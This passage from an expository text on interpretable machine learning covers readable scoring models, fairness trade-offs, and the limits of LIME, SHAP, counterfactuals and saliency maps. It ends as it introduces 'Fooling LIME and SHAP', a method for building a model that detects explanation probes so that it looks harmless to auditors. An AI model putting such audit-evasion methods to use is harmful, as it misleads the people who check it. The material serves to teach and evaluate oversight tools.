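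Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had received the same treatment. The model correctly predicted what happens to asthma patients under the usual care, but the decision was whether to withhold that care. Someone with medical knowledge had to notice the difference. The case is good evidence that readability helps experts check a model before anyone uses it, but much weaker evidence that readability improves decisions about individual patients.

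### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop SLIM, RiskSLIM and CORELS, concluded from work like this that developers should use readable models for decisions such as bail and medical treatment, instead of adding explanations to models that nobody can read (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin, 2018). She reasons that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, users cannot tell when it is wrong.

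Some of Rudin's reasons concern the person making the decision. COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many do not know this. They would see the omission if they could read the model. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% if there are only three entries.

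A model can also be unreadable for commercial reasons. COMPAS's documentation suggests that people could follow its calculation if the company published it. Rudin thinks companies have little reason to publish their models or look for simple ones, because they could not charge for a three-rule list that anyone can copy. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* adds that companies have already invested heavily in black boxes, which take less effort to build, and that this encourages them to sell explanations as a substitute for readable models.

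She therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. The weaker rule seems hard to object to, since a careful buyer would want that information anyway.

Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021) also defend readability, in *Machine learning in medicine*, but on legal grounds. Courts developed their medical negligence rules around human instructions, and these rules become hard to apply if a model's recommendation has the same standing as a doctor's. By contrast, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models*, note that European law promises people an explanation, not a simple model. They add that practitioners sometimes prefer a more complex model,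 such as a deeper tree, because they can justify it more convincingly.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. If they usually were, her proposals would change little. Her claim is about *structured data*, tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or income. She argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data once someone has prepared the features carefully. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and trying again.

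In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and an additive model from her own team won a prize.

More recent lending data are less favourable to readable models. In Alcarva's 2026 comparison, the neural network outperformed the readable model by enough for a lender to notice. Rudin might reply that better features or a more flexible readable model, such as an explainable boosting machine, could close the gap. She may be right, but this has to be tested on each dataset. Her claim that there need not be a trade-off between accuracy and readability still allows for one in many particular cases.

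Readable models are harder to build for images and text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so even a short points table for pixels would be useless. A table of words can work for simple sorting, but it misses most of what depends on word order and context. The most accurate models for images and text are large neural networks, and researchers have tried to make part of the network readable.

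*Prototype networks* compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, the network may match the bird's head, throat and feathers with those of known sparrows and add up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. In a *concept-bottleneck network*, one part estimates human-named concepts, such as wing colour or the presence of a bone spur, and the final prediction uses only those estimates. An expert who sees a wrong estimate can correct it and get a new prediction.

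Neither type is fully readable. A user can follow the last step, but not how the network decided that two throats are similar or that an X-ray contains a bone spur. Rudin accepts both types because she thinks each field should define interpretability for itself. This makes her position easier to defend, but it also means that evidence about points tables does not necessarily apply to these models.

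### Many models with almost the same accuracy

Why should a simple model ever match a complex one? Rudin does not assume that the world is simple. Her argument is about the *Rashomon set*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. It contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

Rashomon set = all models f with error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

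A limited amount of data is not enough to identify one best model, so the set of models with similar accuracy is often large. As evidence, Rudin points out that very different algorithms often achieve similar accuracy on the same data. She argues that if the set contains many different models, some of them can probably be approximated well by simpler functions, so the set is likely to contain a readable model too.

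This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't prove that one exists, because a large set could still contain only complicated models. Developers can find out for a particular dataset by training both simple and complicated models, and they can use CORELS to establish how well the best short rule list fits the training data.

Having several equally accurate models to choose from can be a problem for applicants. Suppose two models are each wrong about 250 of 1,000 applicants, and no applicant is misjudged by both. The models then disagree on 500 applicants, so half would get a different answer depending on which model the bank happened to choose. Because the models are equally accurate, the bank can't use accuracy to decide between them. Rudin sees this freedom to choose as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them.

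Readers should also be careful about what they conclude from a readable model. The line "new job +1" accurately describes the calculation, but another table that predicts equally well might leave jobs out. Retraining on different parts of the data gives some idea of how stable a table is. In the reoffending study, five rounds of training produced identical RiskSLIM tables on two of the Kentucky problems, and four of the five tables matched on the remaining problems.

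### What simplicity can cost in fairness

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a model can itself work against disadvantaged people, although people often expect readable models to be fairer because anyone can inspect them for bias.

In their model, each applicant belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A function f gives the applicant's true quality, which for a loan is the chance of repayment. Once all the features are known, group makes no difference to f. But fewer people in group D have the features that lead to a high f, so the ratio of A to D applicants rises with f. A *simple* model uses only some of the features. It puts applicants who match on those features into one cell and gives them all the cell's average f. The lender approves applicants starting from the cell with the highest average. *Efficiency* is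 the average f of the people approved, and *equity* is the share of them who come from group D.

A model that ignores savings might put 200 applicants in one cell, even though 90% of those with savings will repay, compared with 50% of those without.

| | With savings | Without savings |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 |
| Group D | 40 | 60 |

The average chance of repayment is 74%. If the bank can make 40 loans, it has to pick borrowers at random, so it can expect 74% of the loans to be repaid and half to go to group D. If it can also look at savings and lends first to the 40 people in group D who have them, the repayment rate rises to 90% and every loan goes to group D, so the new rule is better on both measures. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple model, some other rule is at least as good on both measures however many people the lender approves, and strictly better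 on both for some number. To prove this, they move people from group D who are above their cell's average, or people from group A who are below it, into a cell of their own.

Their second theorem concerns incentives. A bank that can see savings learns nothing more from an applicant's group. Once savings are hidden, the group helps predict repayment, because 82% of group A will repay and only 66% of group D. A bank that cared only about repayment would now lend to group A first. Of its 40 loans, 82% would be repaid, compared with 74% if it chose applicants at random, and none would go to group D.

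These theorems do not imply that a more complex model will be fairer. If the bank ranked the 200 applicants by savings, 120 would tie for first, and only a third of them would be from group D. This ranking is more efficient than choosing at random but less equitable. Alcarva's neural network was also more accurate than the readable model but less equal. The better rule in the example achieved both efficiency and equity because it used group membership to favour group D, which the law may forbid a lender to do.

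Complex models can have this problem too. A general version of the first theorem covers any model that ignores group membership, puts people of different quality together and gives them their true average. A points table with accurate risks does this, and so does a huge neural network that never receives information about savings. The missing information causes the harm, and readable models are more exposed to it because their designers leave features out on purpose.

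### Readability by proxy

SLIM counts features, CORELS counts rules, and tree methods count leaves. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance* limited its models for assessing children with torso injuries to fewer than ten logical steps so that doctors could use them in real time. These counts are proxies that a computer can measure in place of how well a person understands the model. Rudin supports short models by citing the old psychological finding that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. That finding about memory does not establish that people make better decisions with five rules than with eight.

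A model can be short and still confuse its readers. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example that predicts a child's age from height and weight, all measured on standardised scales:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

Heavier children are generally older, but the formula seems to imply that they are younger. The minus sign means that among children of the same height, the heavier ones tend to be younger. Someone who had to act on this model could easily misread it, even though it has only two features and, by that usual measure, is about as simple as a model can be.

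Bertsimas and colleagues suggest judging a model by how well someone could build it up in steps. In one example, starting with height reduces the average squared error from 2.04 to 1.13, and adding weight reduces it to 0.25. Starting with weight raises the error to 4.74, so that order explains the same formula poorly. Their method can calculate how much accuracy a developer gives up for a model that is easier to build up, which they call the price of interpretability. They stress that users should help decide what counts as interpretable, and their measure lets users adjust the importance of each step. But the measure is still a formula, and the training does not check whether anyone understands the resulting model.

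Lakkaraju and her co-authors did test their rules on people, but only after the model was trained. A few researchers have gone further and trained linear models to take account of what a doctor already knows, but developers usually just choose how much accuracy to give up for a simpler model. With λ at 0.01, CORELS gives up as much as one percentage point of accuracy to remove one rule. For a bank, this is worthwhile only if its loan officers make better decisions with the shorter list, and finding that out takes an experiment. If they would use three rules no better than six, the bank may have given up as much as three points of accuracy without improving its lending decisions.

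## Explaining the predictions of a model too complex to read

When a bank uses a model too complex to read, a loan officer might want to know why an applicant's predicted risk is high, what would lower it, or how similar applicants turned out. Different kinds of post-hoc explanation suit these questions, and people can easily mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another.

Suppose a complex model gives the following risks of default to applicants who are alike except for their debt and their payment record:

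| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| High debt | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The officer is considering an applicant with both problems, whose predicted risk is 0.60. At this bank, a default costs 1.5 times as much as refusing a good customer, so the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.40.

### LIME

To fit the simple model that LIME uses as its explanation, Ribeiro and colleagues follow four steps:

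1. Describe the case as a list of facts that a program can switch on or off. For a text, these are its words. For a photo, they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Create altered copies of the case by switching off facts at random, and record the complex model's prediction for each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to these predictions, using no more than K facts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

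In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g imitates the complex model f near the case x:

L = sum over the copies z of πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how slowly the weight falls with distance. Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text and images, it is infinite if g uses more than K facts and zero otherwise.

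Our applicant has only four possible versions, so we can fit the linear model by hand. If each altered fact halves a copy's weight, the coefficients are 0.20 for the debt and 0.25 for the missed payment. If each altered fact cuts the weight to a tenth, they are 0.24 and 0.29. With equal weights they are 0.175 and 0.225. For the same credit model and applicant, the coefficients change with the analyst's choice of σ, and the officer would have no way of noticing.

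The analyst also decides what value replaces a fact that is switched off, and replacing high debt with average debt produces different copies from replacing it with no debt. Limiting the list to K facts keeps it short, but an officer can't tell whether a missing fact had no influence or only slightly less influence than the facts listed.

Some behaviour doesn't fit the format. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photos as retro. No single patch of the photo is responsible, so switching off patches can't reveal the reason. A linear model also fits poorly when facts interact. With the halved weights, it gives our applicant a risk of 0.58 instead of 0.60, and someone with neither problem 0.13 instead of 0.20. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the linear model fits and showing users the estimate.

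### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP, like LIME, explains a particular prediction. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members, treating the features as the members and the prediction as their earnings. The features' shares are called *Shapley values*, which *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes as the de facto standard for data in tables.

To see what each feature contributes, start with an applicant who has neither problem and add the problems one at a time. The contributions depend on the order:

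| Order | Debt adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Missed payment first | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The Shapley value is the average over all orders, so the debt's share is 0.175 and the missed payment's share is 0.225. They sum to 0.40, which is the whole difference between 0.20 and 0.60. With d features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

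Here S is a set of features that does not include i, |S| is the number of features in it, and v(S) is the prediction when the program has only those features. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. If there are only two features in total, the fraction is always 1/2.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only way to give each feature a single share that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction minus the starting value. A feature that is absent from the case must get a share of zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its share must not fall. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee all three, but Lundberg and Lee found weights with which LIME's regression calculates Shapley values, and they call this version Kernel SHAP.

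The theorem is about how to divide a number. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that these mathematical properties do not make the result a good explanation for a person with a particular purpose. The two-factor example supports their argument.

### What the shares leave out

Suppose the applicant can pay off his debt before taking the loan. An officer who subtracts the debt's share from his risk gets 0.60 − 0.175 = 0.425, which is above the limit, so she refuses him. But the model predicts 0.35 for someone with low debt and a missed payment, so she should approve him. Removing the debt lowers his risk by 0.25. The share is smaller because it averages that 0.25 with the 0.10 that debt adds for people who have never missed a payment, and he has missed one. Kumar and colleagues point out more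 generally that changing one feature is only one of the many comparisons that go into its share, so the share does not correspond to any specific action.

The shares also don't show the *interaction* between the two problems. Separately, the problems add 0.10 and 0.15, but together they add 0.40, which is 0.15 more than the sum. A second model could predict 0.375 for debt alone and 0.425 for a missed payment alone, with the other two predictions unchanged. It would have no interaction but would give our applicant the same shares. If he paid off his debt, the second model would predict 0.425 and the bank should refuse him, so two models with identical explanations can lead to opposite decisions.

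Analysts can report interactions separately. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes SHAP values for pairs of features, from which one can recover the ordinary shares. In the example, the debt would get 0.10, the missed payment 0.15 and the pair 0.15. The ordinary shares divide the pair's 0.15 equally between the two features. Reporting it separately is more informative, but 20 features form 190 pairs, and few officers will read that many numbers.

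Contributions can cancel out. If debt raised the risk by 0.10 in one order and lowered it by 0.10 in the other, its share would be zero. *Regional Explanations* (2026) warns that a feature can therefore influence a decision and still get a share of zero.

A positive share doesn't mean increasing the feature would raise the score, either. Kumar and colleagues give the formula 2 − (x − 1)², with x averaging zero across the population. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and the Shapley value of x is also 2. He might conclude he should increase x, but any increase would lower his score.

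### Choices behind a SHAP value

The calculation above compared the applicant with someone who has neither problem, but SHAP usually compares his prediction with the average prediction. If half of all applicants have high debt, a fifth have missed a payment, and the two are unrelated, the average prediction is 0.295, and the shares are 0.095 for the debt and 0.21 for the missed payment. The debt's part of the total falls from 44% to 31%, because high debt is common among the people he is now compared with.

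Both calculations are correct, but one explains why his risk is higher than a trouble-free applicant's and the other why it is higher than average. Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be nobody whose prediction equals the average, as in this example. An officer would probably rather know why the applicant's risk is above 0.40.

The analyst also has to decide how to fill in the features missing from S. The *interventional* version draws their values from other applicants without regard to the known features, while the *observational* version draws only values that are plausible given the known features.

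This choice matters when features are correlated. Suppose the bank's data include a late-fee column that always matches the missed-payment column. The observational version treats the two columns as equally informative. The formulas of Kumar and colleagues then raise the debt's share from 0.175 to 0.20 and give the missed payment and the late fee 0.10 each. Debt now looks like the main reason for the refusal, although no prediction has changed. The interventional version gives no credit to a column the model doesn't use, but it requires predictions for people who missed a payment and paid no late fee. No such people exist, so those predictions may be meaningless.

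Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from the lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. In a second test, with simulated drug responses that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking found more of the right genes. The loan result is good evidence about which inputs move the model's prediction, but not about repayment, since nobody in the test changed their finances.

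Readers of a SHAP explanation may not know which version of SHAP produced it. Lundberg and Lee defined the observational version, but according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most common software uses the interventional one.

Finally, most SHAP values are estimates. The 20 features in the German credit data form more than a million possible sets, so programs usually try a sample of them. If a model is linear and its features are independent, each feature's share can be calculated directly, by multiplying its coefficient by its value minus its average.

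### Counterfactual explanations

Someone refused a loan may care less about why the model rated him a high risk than about what would get him approved. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling him about a small change to his details that would have led to a different decision, which he can understand without knowing how the model works. In the paper's example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that he would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

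To find such a change, a program searches for new details x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired prediction. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the applicant's real details. The program increases λ until the prediction is close enough to y′.

The result depends heavily on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. When they measured distance in raw units, changing a student's earlier grades was cheap because grades have a small range, and the answers included impossible grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. They got sensible values by dividing each change by the feature's typical variation:

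d(x, x′) = sum over the features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median distance of feature k's values from their median. This formula also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Even with the better distance, the answers for the two Black students in the example required them to be white. This proves that the predictions depended on race, which an auditor would want to know, but it is useless as advice to the students. Wachter and colleagues add that an answer that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant.

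Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search only among changes that a person can make:

minimise cost(a; x) such that f(x + a) = approve and a is in A(x)

Here a is the change, and A(x) is the set of feasible changes for this person, which excludes getting younger or giving up a doctorate. One of their sample explanations suggests cutting the number of credit cards from five to three, or debt from $3,250 to $1,000. If no feasible change would lead to approval, the program can prove it, at least for linear models. An applicant then knows that he can't get approved while the bank uses this model. For our applicant, removing either the debt problem or the missed payment would bring the risk below 0.40, and removing the missed payment would lower it more. But he can't undo a missed payment, so only the advice to reduce his debt is useful.

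A feasible change to one feature may also change others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times his bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual changes only one number, so he would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to his balance, and he reaches $225,000. The $25,000 raise in the ordinary counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as he needs.

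Side effects can also make the advice fail. An applicant who pays off his debt by emptying his savings account may not improve his score. Karimi and colleagues prove that making the listed changes is generally guaranteed to work only if the changed features do not affect any others.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out cause and effect because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also meant their explanations to help people check records for mistakes. If the bank's letter mentions a missed payment and the applicant never missed one, he can contest the decision regardless of what causes default.

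A counterfactual helps the officer less, since she has to judge the application as it stands. It can show her which facts the decision depends on, so she knows what to verify. But there are usually several possible counterfactuals, and she will only verify the facts in the ones the analyst chose to display.

### Similar past cases

Example-based explanations show the officer what happened to similar applicants. A program uses a measure of similarity to find the closest cases in a collection of past cases, and displays them with their outcomes.

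In their chest X-ray example, Guo and colleagues tried two types of past case as explanations: the closest case with the same prediction and the closest case with a different one. They calculated how well an ideal reasoner could decide from each explanation alone. Both types of past case allowed better decisions than the output of LIME or SHAP. But the patient's features allowed much better decisions than any explanation, so a doctor who looked at similar cases would still need to study the X-ray.

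A handful of cases can easily mislead. If people like our applicant default 60% of the time and the officer sees five of them, there is a 32% chance that at most two defaulted. She might then think the loan is fairly safe. The analyst's measure of similarity also affects what the officer sees, because the borrowers closest in income may have defaulted at a different rate from those closest in payment history.

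Past cases are also a selective record. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends to him. If earlier loan officers approved people with missed payments only when the applicant had a good excuse, those borrowers probably repaid more often than a new applicant without an excuse would. Similarly, the asthma patients looked safe because hospitals had treated them differently.

### Heatmaps

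A list of credits for thousands of pixels would be useless, so programs display the credits as a heatmap, with colours on top of the image. Some heatmaps come from LIME, which covers patches of the image in grey. Others use *gradients*, which measure how much the prediction would change if a pixel changed slightly.

*Integrated Gradients* starts from a reference image, often a black one, and changes it into the real image in small steps. It averages each pixel's gradient over the steps and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change to get the pixel's credit. The credits add up to the difference between the predictions for the two images, just as Shapley values do. *Grad-CAM* uses gradients from a late layer, where each cell of a coarse grid covers a region of the image, so its maps are blurry.

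Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method makes assumptions and that researchers should report theirs alongside the heatmap. They organise the methods by five choices: what an absent feature means, which reference to use, which path to take from the reference to the real case, which alterations count as nearby, and what quantity to preserve when passing credit back through a network.

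The choice of reference image can matter a lot to a doctor. If the reference is all black, a black pixel in the X-ray is the same in both images, so it gets no credit. Air looks black on an X-ray, and air around the lung is a sign that the lung has collapsed. A heatmap made this way could leave blank the area the doctor most needs to check.

The amount attributed to each problem also depends on the path. If the credit model's risk rises evenly between the four values in the table, Integrated Gradients attributes 0.175 to the debt when both problems grow together. A path that adds all the debt first attributes 0.10 to it, and one that adds the debt last attributes 0.25.

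A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not what in those parts mattered. If it colors part of a lung red, the model may have responded to a shadow, a rib, or a tube that staff inserted because they already knew the patient was ill. The doctor has to guess which, and she may well choose whatever she would have looked for herself.

### Explanations written by language models

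Language models can produce explanations in two ways. In one, a separate program calculates the prediction and the shares, and the language model only turns the numbers into sentences. In the other, the language model makes the recommendation itself and then writes reasons for it.

Turning numbers into sentences can introduce mistakes. Given the Shapley values above, a language model might write that paying off the debt would lower the applicant's risk by 17.5 percentage points. That is easy to understand, but the correct figure is 25. An officer could make the same mistake when reading a chart of the values, but she could also read it correctly.

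On the other hand, she can ask a language model exactly what she wants to know. If she asks what would happen without the debt, a language model that can rerun the credit model can give her the right answer, 0.35. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that many people found analysing data through conversation less mentally demanding than using traditional tools. However, the survey found no study of whether such conversational systems should explain the reasons for the actions they recommend.

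A language model generates the explanation of its own recommendation the same way it generates the rest of its text, rather than calculating it from a formula. By contrast, anyone with access to a credit model can recalculate its Shapley values and get the same result, apart from sampling error. The reasons a language model gives may not match what determined its recommendation, and researchers have to test separately whether they do. The developer's instructions, which the loan officer usually doesn't see, also affect how long the explanation is, which facts it mentions and how confident it sounds. One paragraph can mix reasons, what-if claims and remarks about similar borrowers without indicating which rest on a calculation.

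### Explaining a prediction and explaining the world

All of these methods describe predictions or past cases, but someone who wants to change an outcome needs to know what their action would cause. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, write down the two quantities. LIME and SHAP explain

f(x) − f_base

which is the difference between this prediction and a reference prediction. The effect of an action is

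E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x]

which is the average difference, among people with features x, between the outcome with the action and the outcome without it. The model f does not appear in the second formula. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so estimating the difference takes an experiment or assumptions about what causes what. A more faithful explanation of f does not provide either.

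*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, simulates 10,000 customers with subscriptions, so the true effect of every feature is known. They trained a model to predict who would renew and used SHAP to explain it. SHAP correctly showed that the model gave higher predictions to customers who reported more bugs, and those customers did renew more often. But reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and running into one made customers slightly less likely to renew. Customers who needed the product were more likely to renew. They also used it more, so they ran into more bugs, and they were more likely to report them. A company that took the SHAP values as advice would add bugs to its software, which would slightly reduce renewals.

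Discounts slightly increased renewals, but the model associated them with cancellations because sales staff gave the biggest discounts to the least interested customers. None of this matters to a finance department that only wants to forecast revenue.

Statistical adjustment can sometimes recover the true effect. SHAP gave advertising a positive effect on renewals when it actually had none. The researchers corrected this by adjusting for how much customers used the product and when it was last upgraded, which they could do because they had data on both. They could not have adjusted for customers' need for the product, which was missing from the data.

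A lender can run into the same difficulty. If our applicant pays off his debt, the credit model's prediction will fall from 0.60 to 0.35. Whether he becomes more likely to repay depends on why people with high debt default. If the debt itself strains their budgets, paying it off helps. But perhaps people with unstable incomes both borrow more and default more. In that case, if his parents clear the debt for him, his real risk may stay near 0.60, and the bank will approve a loan it should refuse. The name "interventional" for one version of Shapley values can add to the confusion, because the program changes only the model's inputs and nothing in the borrower's life.

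Georgiades and Varnava also compared the two kinds of explanation on real data from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependent ranked 13th among the features that predicted how long people stayed unemployed, but second among those that explained differences in the bonus's effect. The SHAP ranking would therefore give little help to an official deciding whom to offer the bonus. The exact ranks deserve less weight, because the estimated effect for a typical person averaged about twice as large in five reruns as in the main analysis.

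Some researchers now try to estimate causal effects directly. *FADO* (2026) trains a neural network on simulated datasets to estimate how the average outcome would change if someone intervened on each feature. How well this works on real data depends on how closely those data resemble the simulations.

A loan officer who can only approve or refuse an application may not need to know causal effects, as long as the predictions are accurate for the people she approves. She does need to know them if she can also offer a smaller loan or a longer repayment period, since either could change whether the applicant repays. Doctors usually need to know them too, because they choose treatments to change what happens to the patient.

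## Checking whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation can easily be *plausible*, meaning that it looks reasonable to the reader, without being faithful to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture. The edge detector had no access to the classifier or its training data, but its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. A doctor might find a heatmap convincing because it follows the outline of a lung, even though an edge detector could have drawn it.

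Practitioners can check an explanation of a complex model by running tests that a faithful explanation should pass. They can't check it directly, because nobody has a verified account of what the model is doing to compare it with.

### Scrambling the model

If a heatmap describes what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. They recalculated the heatmaps as they went. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many layers they randomized.

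The second test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used a network trained to memorise images with shuffled labels. The network was right on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of the images. If a hospital retrained its model on scans with shuffled diagnoses and got equally convincing heatmaps, the heatmaps could not be explaining how the model connects scans to diagnoses.

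Integrated Gradients is harder to judge. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had scrambled several layers, but the signs of the credits (whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction) stopped matching the original almost as soon as the scrambling began. Someone looking at the maps could easily miss the change.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) sets a standard for how much a method's maps must change when the network is scrambled. A method passes if its maps from before and after scrambling are less alike than the average of 50 random pairs of its maps. On chest X-rays, Guided Backpropagation passed, although it had failed the earlier test. A hospital therefore has to test a method on its own network rather than rely on results from other networks.

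Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two objections to using the test to rank methods. First, it rewards noise, since a method that drew random dots would produce a completely different picture each time and score very well. Second, scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers filter out a patch of grass, the layers above them receive no information about it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank both before and after the scrambling, even though the test rewards change.

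Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues' second objection suggests that even a poor score needs some interpretation, since a faithful map may change only partly. A method is much harder to defend if its maps don't change at all when the whole network is random.

### Deleting inputs and changing the settings

Another test is to delete inputs in the order the explanation ranks them, starting with the most important, and record the prediction after each deletion. If the ranking is right, the prediction should change quickly. For the applicant with high debt and a missed payment, the Shapley values ranked the missed payment first. Removing it lowers his predicted risk from 0.60 to 0.30, while removing the debt instead lowers it only to 0.35, so the ranking passes. But the test checks only the order, so the sizes of the shares can still mislead,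 as they did when the officer subtracted the debt's share from the applicant's risk.

Deletion can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photo full of grey squares. The prediction may then collapse even if the squares cover nothing important. Binder and colleagues reduced this problem by covering regions with a blurred copy of the same image. In their deletion test, Guided Backpropagation did better than several gradient methods that had beaten it in their test that scrambled the network, so the two tests can rank methods differently.

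Hooker and colleagues suggested retraining the model without the deleted inputs. But Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often use explanations because they have no access to the model. Retraining also tests a new model, not the one the bank is using.

Repeating the explanation with other settings takes less work. LIME's coefficient for the applicant's debt ranged from 0.175 to 0.24 as the analyst changed the weights on the altered copies, but the missed payment ranked first every time. The officer can therefore rely on the ranking more than on the numbers. However, repetition only reveals instability, and a stable explanation can still be wrong about the model.

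### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen them give conflicting explanations. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. The interviewees cared whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order, with each counting in the same direction. They didn't mind if the raw values differed, because the methods use different scales.

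The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. If one method's top three features are debt, missed payment and income, and another's are missed payment, debt and age, the lists share two of three features, so their *feature agreement* is 0.67. No feature is in the same position in both lists, so their *rank agreement* is zero. Two stricter measures also require the features to push the prediction in the same direction under both methods. The last two compare how the methods order any features the user chooses, for example when a lender wants to know whether salary matters more than credit score.

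Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, which form 15 pairs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, the two methods in ten of the pairs sometimes ranked the seven features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse on the German credit data, perhaps because it has 20 features. For news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and another gradient method was 0.001 when they ranked single pixels. Sampling error is an unlikely cause of the disagreement, because the researchers used large samples or ran the methods until the results settled.

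Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Suppose a linear credit model adds 0.10 to the predicted risk for every £10,000 of debt. The gradient measures how the prediction changes with debt, so it is the same for every applicant. SHAP compares an applicant's debt with the average, so it assigns debt a contribution of zero for an applicant with average debt. Both results are correct, and the officer should use the one that answers her question.

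Practitioners don't usually settle disagreements this way. Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree. This would spare officers the contradictions, but agreement is weaker evidence of faithfulness if the developers have trained for it.

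### Models built to look harmless

A lender that wanted to discriminate could also try to deceive whoever checks its model. The altered copies that LIME and SHAP show the model often look unlike any real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a program to tell the copies from real records and used it to build a two-faced model:

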